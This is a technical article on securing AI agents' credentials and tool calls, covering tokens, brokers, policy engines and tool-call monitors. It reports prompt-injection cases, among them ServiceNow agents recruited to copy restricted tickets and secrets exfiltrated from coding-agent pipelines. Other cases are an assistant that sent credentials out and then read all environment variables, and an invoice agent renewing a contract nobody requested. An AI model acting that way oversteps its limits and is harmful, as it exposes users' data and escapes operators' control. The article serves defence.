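The agent's software should request only the scopes it needs. If the tool server doesn't specify them, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer might include everything. If the server later refuses an operation for lack of permission, the software can request a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing one. This stops the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but permissions tend to accumulate over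 a long session. A harness should therefore start each new session with only the basic scopes.

None of this applies to tool servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the agent's software. They should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In practice, the credential is often a long-lived key that any code in the same program can read.

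### A ten-minute token against one service account

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose the retailer's agent uses one that can read all 100,000 customers' records, with a key that staff replace every 90 days. A token from the exchange described above would instead give the agent access to one customer's record for ten minutes.

| Event | Service account | Ten-minute token |
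|---|---|---|
| B mistypes an order number and enters A's | The agent reads A's order | The database finds no such order for B |
| A hidden instruction requests last week's most expensive orders | The agent gets them | The agent gets only the logged-in customer's orders |
| A script writes the credential to a log | Every record is exposed for up to 90 days | One record is exposed for up to ten minutes |
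| The harness attaches A's credential to B's session | The agent could already read A's record | The agent can read A's record until the token expires |
| The agent saves A's address in shared memory | B's session may find it | B's session may find it |

These outcomes follow from how the two credentials work, provided the database enforces the token correctly. The token is most useful for blocking lookups that should never succeed. It can't remove data that the agent has already read, so A's address stays in the context and the memory store after 14:10.

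As with the memory filter, the harness has to take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model. The exchange standard offers some protection because the harness must present a token that represents the customer. It can't get access to A's record while A is logged out unless it has stored one of A's tokens. Letting the harness create a token for any customer on demand would recreate the service account's problem.

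The ten-minute limit is arbitrary. If the chat lasts longer, the harness has to repeat the exchange, which adds another request that could fail. A refund that waits two days for the courier's inspection is harder to handle, since A will have left by then. The retailer then needs either a stored refresh token or a separate credential for that one refund, and either would outlast the conversation.

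### Keys that end up in front of the model

Many agents still use permanent keys, which often end up in text that the model reads. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. They took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills in SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and searched the text and code for signs of credentials. They then ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewers classified the results.

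Of the 17,022 skills in the sample, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials, and these contained 1,708 separate issues. Careless developers wrote 437 of these 520 skills, and the other 83 were malicious. The true share of leaking skills may be somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't run skills that contained none of their credential-related keywords.

Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the issues in the careless skills. A developer who prints a key to the screen while testing an ordinary program usually exposes it only to themselves, but in an agent the printed key enters the model's context, where a user can ask for it.

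In the sandbox tests, Chen and colleagues could exploit the leaks in 466 of the 520 skills. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases involving hardcoded keys, but some of the deleted keys survived in more than 50 independent project copies. A key copied this way can still work until someone revokes it. A ten-minute token would probably have expired before anyone copied it.

Skills often run with all the permissions of the program that loads them, so a skill that formats invoices might be able to read the user's cloud passwords even though it doesn't need them.

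According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time.

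The file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, so the assistant read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The case comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product that detected it, and a single case doesn't show how common the problem is. The leak happened because somebody had stored the one token the assistant needed alongside credentials for unrelated systems. Shared memory wasn't necessary for the leak to recur, because each session followed the same project instructions to the same file.

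### Credential brokers

A credential broker stores the API key where the agent cannot read it and adds it to the agent's requests. The agent's code chooses a stored connection, such as "GitHub", and sends a request without a key. The broker checks that the destination matches the connection, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The agent can therefore use GitHub without holding a key that it could print, save or send to an attacker.

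Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic, so the company was assessing its own product. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, with 16 checks whose expected results they had set in advance.

A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no credential. The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs commonly store keys. Nor did the key appear in replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. A request to OpenAI's API, for which the sandbox had no connection, failed for lack of a credential.

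All 16 checks had the expected security result, but one connection failed. The broker put the key for an economic data service in the request's header instead of the web address, where the service required it. Nothing leaked, though the agent couldn't get its data.

The test shows that the product's basic design worked under ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence about attacks, since the researchers didn't test redirects or a compromised destination. They also didn't verify whether the broker keeps tenants apart. If it attached one customer's credential to another's request, data could leak between them even if the model never saw the credential.

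Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats out of 25 for likelihood and impact, before and after adding the broker. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, but the small drop for excess permissions makes sense. If the broker holds a key to every customer's orders, B's session can still request A's order and receive it. The retailer needs a broker that attaches a narrow token for the current customer.

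Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, combines the two measures. The user's main credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a separate token for each session. This token has fewer permissions and can be revoked without cancelling the user's own access. The filtering proxy described earlier checks for the same token. Code inside the machine may be able to steal the token, but it gives much less access than the main credentials.

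### Limits of a narrow token

A token can't be narrower than the service allows. If the courier offers only "read all shipments" and "manage all shipments", the retailer can't get a token for only A's parcel. Detailed permissions would help, but each service defines its own. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, June 2026 draft) notes that the standard gives programs no way to look up which permission descriptions a service accepts, so their developers have to agree on them separately. There is also no standard way to tell which of two descriptions permits less.

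The retailer could put its own small service in front of the courier's. That service would accept a token for A, call the courier with the broad key and return only A's shipment. The broad key would still exist, but neither the model nor its tools could use it directly. The retailer would have to write and maintain the service's access checks, and a mistake in them could expose every shipment.

Users can also bypass a narrow connection. NordLayer described an employee whose assistant couldn't reach certain pages on Confluence, a documentation system, through the company's MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and it did. An operator who restricts the official connection therefore also has to restrict who can create other tokens.

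Tokens don't usually limit what an agent uses data for. A's token lets the agent read A's address, which the agent may need to book a courier. The token doesn't stop the agent from putting the address in a message to B, because by then the address is text in the context and sending it doesn't involve the order database. Preventing that takes rules on individual tool calls, which the next section covers.

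Short-lived tokens don't help much if an unused agent can keep obtaining new ones. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180. Anyone outside the company could potentially start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because the web address that triggered them required no authentication. Across all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys in their configuration.

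The figures cover only one vendor's customers. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 days without activity doesn't prove that nobody needs an agent, though a quarterly schedule is a harder explanation to accept for 180 days. Arrakis's chief executive says nobody removes the access because, in most companies, nobody owns the agent. The operator could assign each agent an owner and let the agent's right to obtain tokens expire unless the owner renews it.

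### When an administrator's agent reads a stranger's ticket

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own greater authority on behalf of someone with less. The usual remedy is to run the agent with the user's permissions, which would have stopped B from reading A's order. However, a test on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, showed that an agent with the user's permissions can still be a confused deputy.

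The security vendor AppOmni published the test by its researcher Aaron Costello, and The Hacker News (2025) covered it in November. Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

The ordinary user opened a ticket whose description contained hidden instructions to copy in the text of a ticket the user couldn't read. When the administrator triggered the instructions, the first agent called the second, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data outside the company.

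ServiceNow's agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts them. Here the administrator started them and was allowed to read both tickets. The instructions came from someone with far fewer permissions, but a token records only the user and the agent, so one that correctly identified the administrator would have passed every check.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* later reported that the feature that lets agents recruit each other was still on by default. Costello thinks it should be off unless customers turn it on. He recommends human approval before agents change records or send email, and separate teams of agents for separate tasks, so that a harmless agent can't recruit a powerful one. He acknowledges that approval makes the agents less automatic.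 AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks.

A token for the task could also have limited the damage. An agent's permissions can be the overlap of three sets:

$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is what the user may do, $P_{\text{agent}}$ is what the operator allows this agent to do for anyone, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is what the current job requires. The administrator and the agent that managed records were each allowed to access both tickets, but categorising one ticket required access only to that ticket. If the platform had exchanged the administrator's token for one limited to that ticket, the second agent couldn't have read the other ticket.

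Giving a second agent a narrower token works only if that agent has to use it. Arrakis found agents that passed tasks to others running under separate credentials, so the first agent received results that its own permissions didn't cover. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture of both.

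## Checking each tool call against the task

An agent with a narrow, short-lived token can still make a call that isn't part of its task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The agent has a valid credential for the payment system, and the vendor and amount may be within its limits. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

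An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may instead decide that the renewal helps with its task, and checks on the credential, the vendor and the amount would not stop it. To catch this, an operator can put a policy engine between the agent and its tools, which is a program outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each tool call.

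### From a proposed call to a decision

The harness sends every proposed tool call to the policy engine before carrying it out. The engine gets the tool's name and arguments from the call, the user's identity from the login, and the task from a record the model can't edit, such as the category of the support request. It then applies the rules and allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

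Under default-deny, the engine refuses any call that no rule covers. A short policy for the retailer's support agent might look like this:

```
customer = identity from the login
task     = late parcel

allow   read_order(order)         if owner(order) = customer
allow   track_parcel(order)       if owner(order) = customer
allow   reply(recipient, text)    if recipient = customer
ask     refund(order, amount)     if owner(order) = customer
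refuse  everything else
```

Suppose customer B's order number is 4417. B types it correctly, and the model requests `read_order(4417)`. The engine finds the rule for that tool, looks up the order's owner in the database and gets B. Since B is the logged-in customer, the call goes ahead.

Suppose B swaps the last two digits and types 4471, which is customer A's order. The same rule applies, but the owner is A, so the condition fails and the engine refuses the call. The harness returns a message to the model that there is no such order for this customer, and the model can ask B to check the number. The message leaves out that the order belongs to somebody else because that would confirm that the order exists.

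The narrow token described earlier would also have stopped that lookup, but the policy can block more because it depends on the task. If the agent tried to change B's delivery address during this conversation, the engine would refuse, even though B owns the account and the token might permit the change. A policy for customers who have moved house would allow it.

As with the memory filter, the engine has to look up the order's owner itself instead of taking it from the model.

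It also helps to tell the model why the engine refused a call. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three responses on 70 test cases in which its policy blocked calls. The agent completed 60% of the users' tasks when it received a specific reason, 53% with only a general refusal and 50% with no message.

### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider.

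AgentSpec allows any call that no rule blocks, which is the opposite of default-deny. This works for known dangers, but the retailer would have to foresee every call that could expose another customer's data.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on dangerous requests, not on prompt injection. They gave a programming agent 750 requests in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. According to totals calculated from their results, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

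The researchers also tested AgentSpec on a household robot agent. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in some categories, but it didn't carry out any when AgentSpec was used. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' risk descriptions, so preventing hazardous actions would probably be harder in a real deployment.

An operator can also use a general-purpose policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, which companies already use to control access to ordinary software. Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend both in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They call default-deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for agent security. AWS developed Cedar, so it has an interest in the recommendation, and the article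 gives no attack or delay figures for either engine.

Hand-written rules are practical for a retailer with a dozen kinds of support request. An office assistant might receive any request, so nobody can write a policy for each one in advance.

### Rules for requests that nobody anticipated

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy when a task begins. Its only inputs are the user's request and the available tools, so a malicious document can't influence the initial rules.

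The agent may need more permissions as it works. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks it to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent now needs to read other emails and post a message. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

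The model can propose new rules after each tool result, but Progent treats stricter and looser rules differently. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that a policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

This means that $P'$ allows nothing that $P$ would refuse. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks whether this holds. If the new policy would allow any additional call, an approver has to accept it first. The approver could accept the rules for the Slack summary and reject one for forwarding the inbox.

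Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian published in 2025, also writes a policy for each task using only trusted information. Ma and colleagues report that it completed 60% of 20 Linux tasks, but their summary doesn't include an attack rate or results without Conseca for comparison. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca relies on a model to write the rules and has no deterministic check on the result.

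MetaPermit divides the work differently. People write one fixed set of rules for all tasks, and a model answers five questions about each proposed call:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- How clear is the request?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

For example, Alice asks her agent to return 1,500 dollars that Bob overpaid. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send her the money instead. If the agent proposes that transfer, the model should answer that a transfer serves Alice's goal but that her request doesn't justify Eve as the recipient. A fixed rule refuses every call with unjustified arguments. A transfer to Bob passes because his account matches the request. If the model's answer is unreadable, MetaPermit refuses the call.

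Shi et al. and Ma et al. both used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Shi et al. also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), and Ma et al. also used AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks.

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Completed tasks, without and with the system | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
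| AgentSpec, household robot | Not tested | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks | About 1 ms to check a rule's conditions |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change reported | Not reported |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change reported | Not reported |
| MetaPermit with Qwen3-235B, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% under attack | A model call for each new check |
| MetaPermit with MiniMax-M2.7, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 2.85% → 0.08% | 62.8% → 53.9% under attack | A model call for each new check |

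These results all date from 2025 or 2026, but Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was fairly easy to attack. A policy has less to prevent when the model already resists attacks well. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted about 97% of attacks without help, so MetaPermit reduced successful attacks by less than three percentage points. It also reduced completed tasks by nearly nine points. That could still be worthwhile for a bank, where one bad transfer may cost more than several unfinished tasks.

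In the test behind Progent's 1.0% attack success rate, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every request for more permissions, to represent a careless user. The result therefore shows how well the model wrote and updated the rules without anyone using the solver's warnings. With the initial policy alone, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a careful person reviewed the rules, none did.

None of these tests measured leaks from one customer's session to another's. For the mistyped order number, the retailer needs only the ownership rule, which it can write without a model.

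### When a model writes a bad rule

A model can write rules that are too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. For the programming agent, some rules protected the system files named in the examples but missed similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a warning about pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant. The robot rules caught 71% of the hazardous cases, and about 96% of the cases they flagged were hazardous.

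Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. The model allowed them because they seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think a person who didn't know which tools to trust might make the same mistake. Hand-written rules that drew on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped all the attacks.

Rule updates carry another risk, because the model has to read tool results to write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious result could cause Progent to relax its rules. The solver would detect the change, but detecting it helps only if the approver sometimes refuses.

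MetaPermit's rules are fixed, but the answers it feeds into them can vary. Ma and colleagues repeated each of 50 checks 20 times with identical inputs. MetaPermit's decision was the same every time for only 42% of the checks, compared with 32% when a model made the decision directly. An operator can trace a MetaPermit decision to a particular answer and rule, but can't assume that repeating the same call will produce the same decision.

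The attributes did hold up against a direct attack. The researchers submitted 95 malicious calls with text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to give. The text changed the model's answer about risk in about 17% of the calls, but MetaPermit refused all 95 because the model still classified the arguments as not matching the user's request.

An operator can limit the damage from bad generated rules by setting fixed rules that override them. Progent supports this with layers for the organisation, the developer and the user. If the retailer's security staff forbid access to other customers' orders, no rule a model writes for a task can restore that access.

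The upper layer can also allow too much. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent's fixed rules always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. The retailer shouldn't always allow order lookups, because an agent that reads A's order in B's session already has data it shouldn't have.

### How often checks block harmless work

How much MetaPermit reduces task completion depends heavily on how predictable the tasks are. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion fell only from 72.0% to 69.4% on AgentDojo, but from 54.5% to 29.7% on AgentDyn's software development tasks. With Qwen3-235B, completion on the same AgentDyn tasks fell from 69.1% to 19.2%.

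Some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to act on useful instructions from other people. MetaPermit treats arguments that appear only in retrieved content as suspicious, which probably explains part of the loss. For example, if B asks the agent to follow the instructions in the courier's email, the necessary details will be in the email and not in B's request.

A check can also fail because circumstances change before the action is taken. For example, the engine might approve B's refund just before an employee withdraws permission for it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* by changing database records between the check and the action. An application that checked before writing to the database made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same share as one that didn't check.

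The solution is to check again as part of the write, but the operator has to choose what to check. Zheng and colleagues compared three options in cases where something had changed but the action was still safe.

| Condition for refusing the write | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything in the database has changed | 100% |
| The record has changed since the agent read it | 80% |
| The action no longer meets its safety requirements | 0% |

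None of the three allowed an unsafe change under the conditions the researchers specified. But the most precise check depends on somebody listing all the safety requirements. When the researchers added five hazards that weren't on the list, it missed all five.

### Asking a person to decide

When the rules can't settle a case, the engine can refer it to a person for approval, as the sample policy does for refunds. Human approval is a reasonable fallback for a few important actions, but it becomes weaker the more often people have to give it.

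Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Judging that would require knowing how many harmful requests they approved. But Anthropic also saw users' attention decline, an effect known as approval fatigue, which makes them more likely to approve a harmful request without reading it.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. A programmer can supervise a single session this way, but the retailer's staff can't watch thousands of support conversations.

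Anthropic later let a model handle the safer approvals in Claude Code's auto mode. This reduces the number of prompts, but the model can misjudge an action. It catches about 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps.

Progent reduces the number of questions by asking only when a change would loosen the rules. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates would have done so. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected record and the destination. For the retailer, "Refund 40 dollars to customer B for order 4417" is much easier to judge than "Allow the refund tool?" OpenAI also prefers temporary permission over permanently expanding the agent's access.

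The engine also has to send approval requests to the right person. B can confirm a change to B's own address but shouldn't be able to approve a lookup of A's order. The customer in a conversation may be the attacker, so requests that affect anyone else should go to the retailer's staff.

### Permitted calls that leak data together

A policy engine that checks each call separately can allow every step of a leak. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, demonstrated this by testing automated pipelines that use coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to handle software projects.

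In the basic attack, an outsider proposes a code change with a bug report that contains commands. The agent reads the report and asks to run them. The harness approves commands that appear safe, such as when they only read data. The agent then posts the output in the project's discussion, as it normally does. Reading data and posting results are both permitted, but together they can publish a secret. Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's pipeline in its default configuration.

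Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported and paid him for the findings. Meged says that each fix closed the flaw he had reported, but that he also learned from it where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets through a channel that all the earlier fixes had left open and that needed no outgoing connection to an attacker.

In Google's pipeline, the software ran a command without enforcing a restriction the operator had configured. Google's security advisory has the maximum severity score of 10, and the company described its fix as an update to its trust model. In OpenAI's Codex, several stages of a job could share a workspace, and a later stage trusted what an earlier one had written there. The article doesn't describe a specific fix for Codex.

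This is mainly Meged's account, and Novee sells automated security testing. Still, he sensibly recommends that a harness check data again when a later step uses it, because a command that only reads a file is no longer harmless if its output goes to a public page.

The retailer's agent could leak data in the same way across two sessions, by saving A's address in shared memory and later including it in a reply to B. If the policy permits saving notes and searching memory, every call passes. The rule for replies checks that B is the recipient but doesn't check where the text came from.

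Progent wouldn't help with that last step, because it controls tool calls and doesn't cover attacks that affect only the agent's text output. In a support conversation, the reply is the most direct way for data to reach the wrong customer.

AgentSpec's rules can examine the record of the session so far, so the retailer could forbid public posts after the agent has read a customer's order. OpenAI recommends testing capabilities together, such as access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company. But people have to think of each dangerous combination, and the record of B's session doesn't show that the address came from A's. To detect that, the engine would need labels that follow the address from one session to the next.

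A log of individual calls may not reveal the leak afterwards. Anthropic warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

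## Detecting unusual sequences of tool calls

A policy engine may permit every tool call involved in a leak, so some operators also examine the order of the calls. A monitor records an agent's sequence of tool calls, compares it with sequences from earlier runs presumed harmless, and raises an alert if they differ enough.

The method comes from research on ordinary software. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls that programs such as the mail server sendmail made in normal use, and stored the short patterns they formed. When an attack made a program behave unusually, its system calls formed patterns not in the store. They ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file the program opened, because the order alone was enough to expose several attacks.

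Ignoring the arguments is riskier with agents, because when the retailer's agent sends customer A's address to customer B, the address is in the arguments and the order of the calls may be normal.

### Scoring a run against past runs

A basic sequence monitor needs only the session's identifier and the name and time of each tool call. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording much more, including the author of every change to memory and the memory entries behind each response. It's a position paper, so it doesn't test whether these records help. The threats it lists include disclosure between contexts, with causes including shared memory pools and mixed-up cache entries.

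The operator can learn a baseline from the log by counting how often each call is followed by each of the others. If the retailer's agent made another call after `read_order` 1,000 times last month, and 800 of those calls were `track_parcel`, the estimated probability of `track_parcel` after `read_order` is 0.8. This is a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of the next call depends only on the current one.

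The monitor can score a new run of calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$ by how improbable its transitions are on average:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} -\ln P(c_{t+1}\mid c_t)$$

| Run | Transition probabilities | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order`, `track_parcel`, `reply` | 0.8 and 0.9 | (0.22 + 0.11) / 2 | 0.16 |
| `read_order`, `export_orders`, `upload_file` | 0.01 and 0.02 | (4.61 + 3.91) / 2 | 4.26 |

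The operator then chooses a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of past runs exceeded. A transition that never occurred in the baseline would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so operators usually add a small count to every possible pair. If the retailer's agent has 20 tools and the operator adds one to each count, the probability of a call that never followed `read_order` becomes 1/1,020.

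Averaging can hide a single strange step in a long run. If a run has 49 transitions with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.01, its score is only 0.20. If transitions were scored three at a time, the group containing the strange step would score 1.61, which is much easier to notice.

A first-order model also misses sequences that are unusual only as a whole. An agent might often search the web after reading an order and often send an email after searching the web, but rarely do all three in a row. The operator could look at three calls at a time instead of two, but 20 tools allow 8,000 possible triples, compared with 400 pairs, so most triples would seldom or never appear in the baseline.

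### A leak with a normal score

Suppose the harness loads A's note into B's session. The agent reads B's order, tracks the parcel and tells B that the parcel is with the neighbour at A's new address. The calls are still `read_order`, `track_parcel` and `reply`, so the score is still 0.16. Looking at longer sequences wouldn't help, because the names and order of the calls haven't changed.

The mistyped order number has the same effect. Whether the agent reads order 4417 or 4471, the monitor records one `read_order` call.

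Sequence monitoring is more useful when a leak makes the agent behave differently. For example, a hidden instruction in a PDF might make the support agent list last week's most expensive orders, which it wouldn't normally do after opening a complaint. An attacker who knows which sequences of tool calls are normal could still try to keep to them.

Comparing sessions can reveal patterns that don't show up in a single sequence of tool calls. To detect malicious documents, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that keeps appearing in the retrieval results of unrelated users' sessions. The retailer could use the same retrieval log to find a private note that the harness has loaded for dozens of customers.

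### Sequence rules and trained detectors

An operator can also write rules for dangerous sequences instead of learning what is normal. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from uploading a file after it reads a customer's record. Such rules extend the checks on individual calls described earlier, but broad ones can flag a lot of ordinary work.

Zheng and colleagues cite *Formal runtime verification for tool-using LLM agents* (Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), in which monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. According to Zheng and colleagues, the monitors replayed recorded runs and checked them against generic rules written in a formal logic. The result applies to generic rules, so a retailer that wrote rules for its own dozen kinds of request might get fewer false alarms.

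Other detectors learn from examples. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, describes a small neural network that checks whether a sequence of steps suits the task and is internally coherent. One part of the network converts the task into a list of 128 numbers, $v_t$. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers, $v_s$, and tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. With $d$ as the distance between two lists and $v_s'$ as the steps for a different task, training reduces

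$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\ d(v_t,v_s)-d(v_t,v_s')+1\bigr)+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term trains the network to place a task closer to its own steps than to another task's. The second penalises reconstruction errors, which should be larger for steps in an unfamiliar order. On a validation set, the network trained with both terms had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the first term alone and 0.75 for the second. F1 combines recall, the share of anomalies that a detector flags, with precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

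Advani trained the network on 5,752 harmless runs. For most of the harmless test runs, GPT-5 produced a faulty copy by inserting one to three wrong steps. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searches for new applications to download. The network caught 91% of the faulty copies. Its reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged roughly 5% of the harmless runs. It did worse on long runs, with an F1 score of 0.87 for runs of 11 or more steps, compared with 0.96 for runs of two to five.

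Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failures in systems with several agents. Advani included no harmless runs from either source, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may have flagged some of these runs because their format was unfamiliar.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to find faulty runs and identify the first wrong step. They had a model try to make a faulty version of each of 34,436 good runs, which worked for 31,742 of them, and paired each faulty run with its original. Some faulty runs failed at the task, some took unnecessary steps, and others continued after the agent should have stopped.

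TrajAD detected 82% of the faults, while the same model without the extra training detected 69%. TrajAD identified and described the exact faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with 6% without the training. If the reported precision refers to faulty runs, TrajAD also flagged about 17% of the fault-free runs.

TrajAD's definitions of faults don't include leaks. If the agent completes B's task without wasted steps but includes A's address in the answer, the run would probably count as normal.

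*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes another system, TraceAegis, which builds a graph of each run and compares it with templates learned from earlier runs. It reportedly has an F1 score above 0.94, but someone must supply labelled templates for each scenario. That would be feasible for the retailer's standard requests but difficult for a general office assistant. Zavrak's summaries of other systems need some caution, because Zavrak calls Trajectory Guard rule-based, while Advani describes it as a trained network.

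### Reading the content of the calls

Zavrak tested how much a detector gains from reading the arguments and results of tool calls. One version used only metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the response). Another used embeddings of the arguments and responses.

The main test used RAS-Eval, with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. A neural network scored 0.64 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 with content.

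Content helped so much because the attacks mostly changed the text, not the choice of tools. For example, an attacker might replace a file path in a call or change a safety check's result from false to true. Leaks between customers also usually change the text, so the result is a good reason not to rely on tool names alone.

In one test, the neural network caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that altered just the arguments. Zavrak suggests that replacing one file path or document number changes the embedding too little for the network to detect. Order numbers such as 4417 and 4471 differ even less, and neither shows who owns the order. A content detector can recognise an address in a reply, but it needs ownership labels, which the next section covers, to determine whose address it is.

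The high scores may also come partly from the detector learning to recognise GLM-4-Flash's writing style, because all the attacks targeted that model while the harmless sessions came from eight models. Zavrak ruled this out for the metadata but not for the content.

On ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 shorter runs with subtler attacks, XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.758. These attacks were also made for research, and Zavrak had no attacks from live systems.

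### Asking a model to judge the run

A general-purpose language model can read the task and the run, then judge whether anything is wrong. Advani compared Trajectory Guard with several such judges. On the runs that GPT-5 had altered, Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 98% of the faults and GPT-4o mini caught 97%, both more than Trajectory Guard. They were slower, taking 603 and 735 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. Both are old models, so current ones may do better.

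The delay would hardly matter if the retailer checked each reply once, but if it checked ten tool calls in a conversation separately, Gemini 1.5 Flash would add about six seconds.

Claude Code's auto mode also relies on a model's judgement. Anthropic reports the 83% catch rate mentioned earlier and says that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but gives no sample sizes alongside these rates. Auto mode catches overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and these aren't the same as leaks.

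The 0.4% is a rate per command. If a session contains 20 harmless commands and the errors are independent, the classifier blocks at least one of them in 7.7% of sessions. That may be acceptable for a programmer who can approve the blocked command by hand, but a customer waiting for a refund cannot do that.

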